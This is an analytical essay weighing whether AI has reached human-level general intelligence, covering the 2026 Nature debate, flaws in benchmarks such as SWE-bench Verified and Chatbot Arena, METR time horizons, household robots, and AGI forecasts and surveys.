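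The standard Burnell and colleagues describe, beating the median person at all ten abilities, is also demanding for people. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be higher, but most people would still fail. A machine that fails could still do better work than most people.

People can cover for one another's weaknesses. For example, someone with a poor memory may work beside a colleague with a good one. But a thousand copies of one model all have the same weakness, so an employer who wanted to replace a whole department would have more reason to worry about the model's worst ability than about any one employee's.

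### The claim that human-level AI has arrived

In the *Nature* Comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. They take general intelligence to mean the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", so a few missing abilities would not rule it out.

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, sets out the reasoning of Chen and colleagues. People infer that others are intelligent from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and they think we should judge machines the same way. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than LLMs have already provided.

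They also answer several common objections. LLMs do not set their own goals, but neither did the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when consulted. LLMs need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. LLMs have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

These answers address intelligence better than they address replacement. A machine that works like the oracle could replace someone who answers questions, but not a manager whose job is to notice problems that nobody has asked about. The chess comparison works once a machine has learned the skill, but not for jobs that provide too few examples to learn from. In a comment on the Daily Nous article, Daniel Story also noted that it is inconsistent for Chen and colleagues to define general intelligence by what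 humans can do and then call it biased to expect the human abilities that involve a body.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected there that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. In principle, a machine could look up a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation in a gigantic table without being intelligent. Vannacci (2026) makes a related objection in *AI and the human mind*, published in *Nature*. He says we know that LLMs work by statistically predicting tokens. This explains their behaviour without supposing that they are intelligent, whereas we have no such explanation for people.

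Vannacci's argument oddly relies on our ignorance of the brain. If neuroscientists one day explained exactly how neurons produce a proof, the same reasoning would imply that mathematicians need no intelligence to produce one. A more sensible view, which Marr's levels allow, is that an explanation in terms of neurons or tokens can be true alongside one in terms of reasoning. Both objections concern what deserves to be called intelligence. Whatever we called it, Maudlin's table, if it could exist, could do the job of anyone whose work consisted of typed conversation.

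Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, that high test scores do not show that a system is reliable in unfamiliar situations. In one study they cite, people and LLMs judged how trustworthy news sources were. Their classifications often agreed, but when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers. An editor could not safely hand decisions over to such a system, even if it was usually right.

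Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but this is a forecast, and it depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. The occupational studies they cite date from 2023. They also play down AI's mathematical results as recombinations of existing techniques, but they made that judgement before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts.

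### Whether the tests can be trusted

Test scores can mislead. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in published software by running the software's own tests on each fix. Landgrebe and Smith describe OpenAI's February 2026 audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 were faulty, and some of their tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory, which strongly suggests that the models had seen those fixes in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

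Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the benchmark overstated what models could do, but only one of its two faults would cause that. Leaked answers raise scores, while tests that reject correct solutions lower them. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set, so a model that fixed every problem correctly might have scored only about 84%. By early 2026, the leading models were scoring around 80%, and nobody could tell from that figure how good they were.

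Leaks of test questions into training data are hard to detect. In one study, researchers hid one of the wrong answers in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess it, which is difficult to explain unless they had seen the questions before. According to Landgrebe and Smith, a review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects every kind of leak.

Companies can also select flattering results. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. If ten versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance, the highest score will overstate that version's ability.

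Landgrebe and Smith concede that none of this proves AGI is impossible, because each audit found only a particular fault in one test. They also accept that models continue to improve, though more modestly, on tests designed to resist leaks. The faults are a reason to distrust particular scores, whichever side cites them.

### Evidence from real work

In one respect, real work is a better guide than tests to what machines can do, because nobody has the answers in advance. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise this work. The increase is remarkable if the figures are right, but Anthropic assessed its own product and used its own models as raters.

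The independent study *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) found a clear limit to what agents can do in research. It gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may be hard to please, though they are also unusually well placed to notice a poor answer.

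Both findings could be accurate, because a laboratory can hand over a lot of well-defined work to machines while its researchers still decide which questions matter and whether the results answer them. Even Landgrebe and Smith say that LLMs are very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output.

How much work machines seem able to do also depends on whether researchers test single tasks or whole projects. In OpenAI's 2025 GDPval study, professionals compared AI systems' work with that of human experts on tasks from 44 occupations, and judged the best model's work as good or better in just under half of cases. The Remote Labor Index, published a few weeks later, gave AI agents complete freelance projects such as architectural drawings and video animations. The best agent produced acceptable work for only 2.5% of them. Newer systems will have improved on both scores,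 but a firm that wants to replace a person needs a system that can complete whole projects.

#### Long tasks and reliability

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This 50% time horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) says that METR can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that limit.

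Few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time. In November 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. METR fits a curve equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two estimates imply a *k* of about 0.58, so the model would complete about 63% of two-hour tasks. At 99% reliability, the same curve gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure is not to be taken seriously, because a few faulty tasks would be enough to distort it, but it shows how little a 50% horizon reveals about work that has to be right nearly every time.

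Reliability is improving quickly too. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimates that METR's 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, the 27-minute horizon would have reached nearly three hours by October 2026. If such a system can tell which of its attempts failed, a person needs to check only those. Otherwise, someone has to check everything.

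### Robots in unfamiliar places

In 1970, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* cites this prediction along with the "coffee test", often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make coffee.

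Robots have begun to do chores in unfamiliar homes. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence showed its π0.5 system tidying kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data, though the company acknowledged that the system often made mistakes. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, which tested simulated robots on 50 household chores, the winning team scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished chores. When the company 1X began taking orders for a home robot in October 2025, it planned to have staff remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned.

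Factories are easier because engineers can arrange the workplace around the machine. Figure, another robotics company, reported in 2025 that its humanoid robots had spent months loading metal parts at a BMW plant, but only repeating a single task. These results are about a year old or more, and most come from the companies themselves, so they are a poor guide to exactly what robots can do in late 2026.

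Whether these failures count against AGI depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its motors and sensors. Burnell and colleagues include movement among the outputs a general system should be able to produce. Even on the narrower definition, some of the difficulty is cognitive, since a robot with good motors may still be unable to find the cups in a strange kitchen.

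### Forecasts

Forecasts of AGI differ partly because forecasters are predicting different things. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median date of 2050 from its panel of experts. The definition is demanding because the AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, gave a median of 2047.

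Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the experts gave a median probability of 80%. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would therefore give AGI only about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. However, the institute says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, forecasts an "automated coder" around the end of this decade. Such a system could replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI, but it would not have to choose good research questions or practise law. The forecast is therefore compatible with the experts' estimate of 2050, although Kokotajlo and his colleagues think that automating coding would speed up everything that follows.

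Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review such forecasts for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

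Sarma and colleagues explain this 69-year gap by saying that full automation also requires firms to adopt the machines. But for both questions, respondents were told to ignore adoption and consider only whether machines could do the work better and more cheaply. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The gap therefore suggests that many researchers had no settled view and that the wording of the question strongly influenced their answers.

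#### How far forecasters use neuroscience

Forecasters once treated understanding the brain as an obvious part of building human-level AI. At a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research, organisers asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Half of the 89 respondents thought it would take more than 50 years or never happen. Only five thought researchers already understood enough.

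In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 people, most of them AI researchers and theorists, for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate gave a 50% chance of this by 2040. When asked which kinds of research would contribute most, 42% chose algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience and 40% chose artificial neural networks, the method behind today's leading systems.

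Müller and Bostrom looked for a link between the approach people favoured and the dates they predicted, but found no relevant one. People who expected help from neuroscience evidently did not think that gaps in knowledge of the brain would make the wait longer. The survey can't show why, since Müller and Bostrom did not ask respondents how well they thought scientists understood the brain.

Later forecasters have mostly used the brain to estimate how much computation a machine would need. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy combined estimates of the brain's computation with trends in the price of computing to predict when training a system as capable as the brain would become affordable. Her method did not require an explanation of how the brain imagines or reasons. The AI Futures forecasters rely heavily on METR's time horizons, which measure machines' performance only against the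 time people take on the same tasks.

Sarma and colleagues think forecasters draw on too few disciplines. They recommend bringing in cognitive scientists, econometricians, historians of technology and researchers who study complex systems, but they do not mention neuroscientists. A neuroscientist might help by identifying a human ability that current tests overlook. But discovering how the hippocampus builds a scene would not change METR's time horizons or the price of computing.
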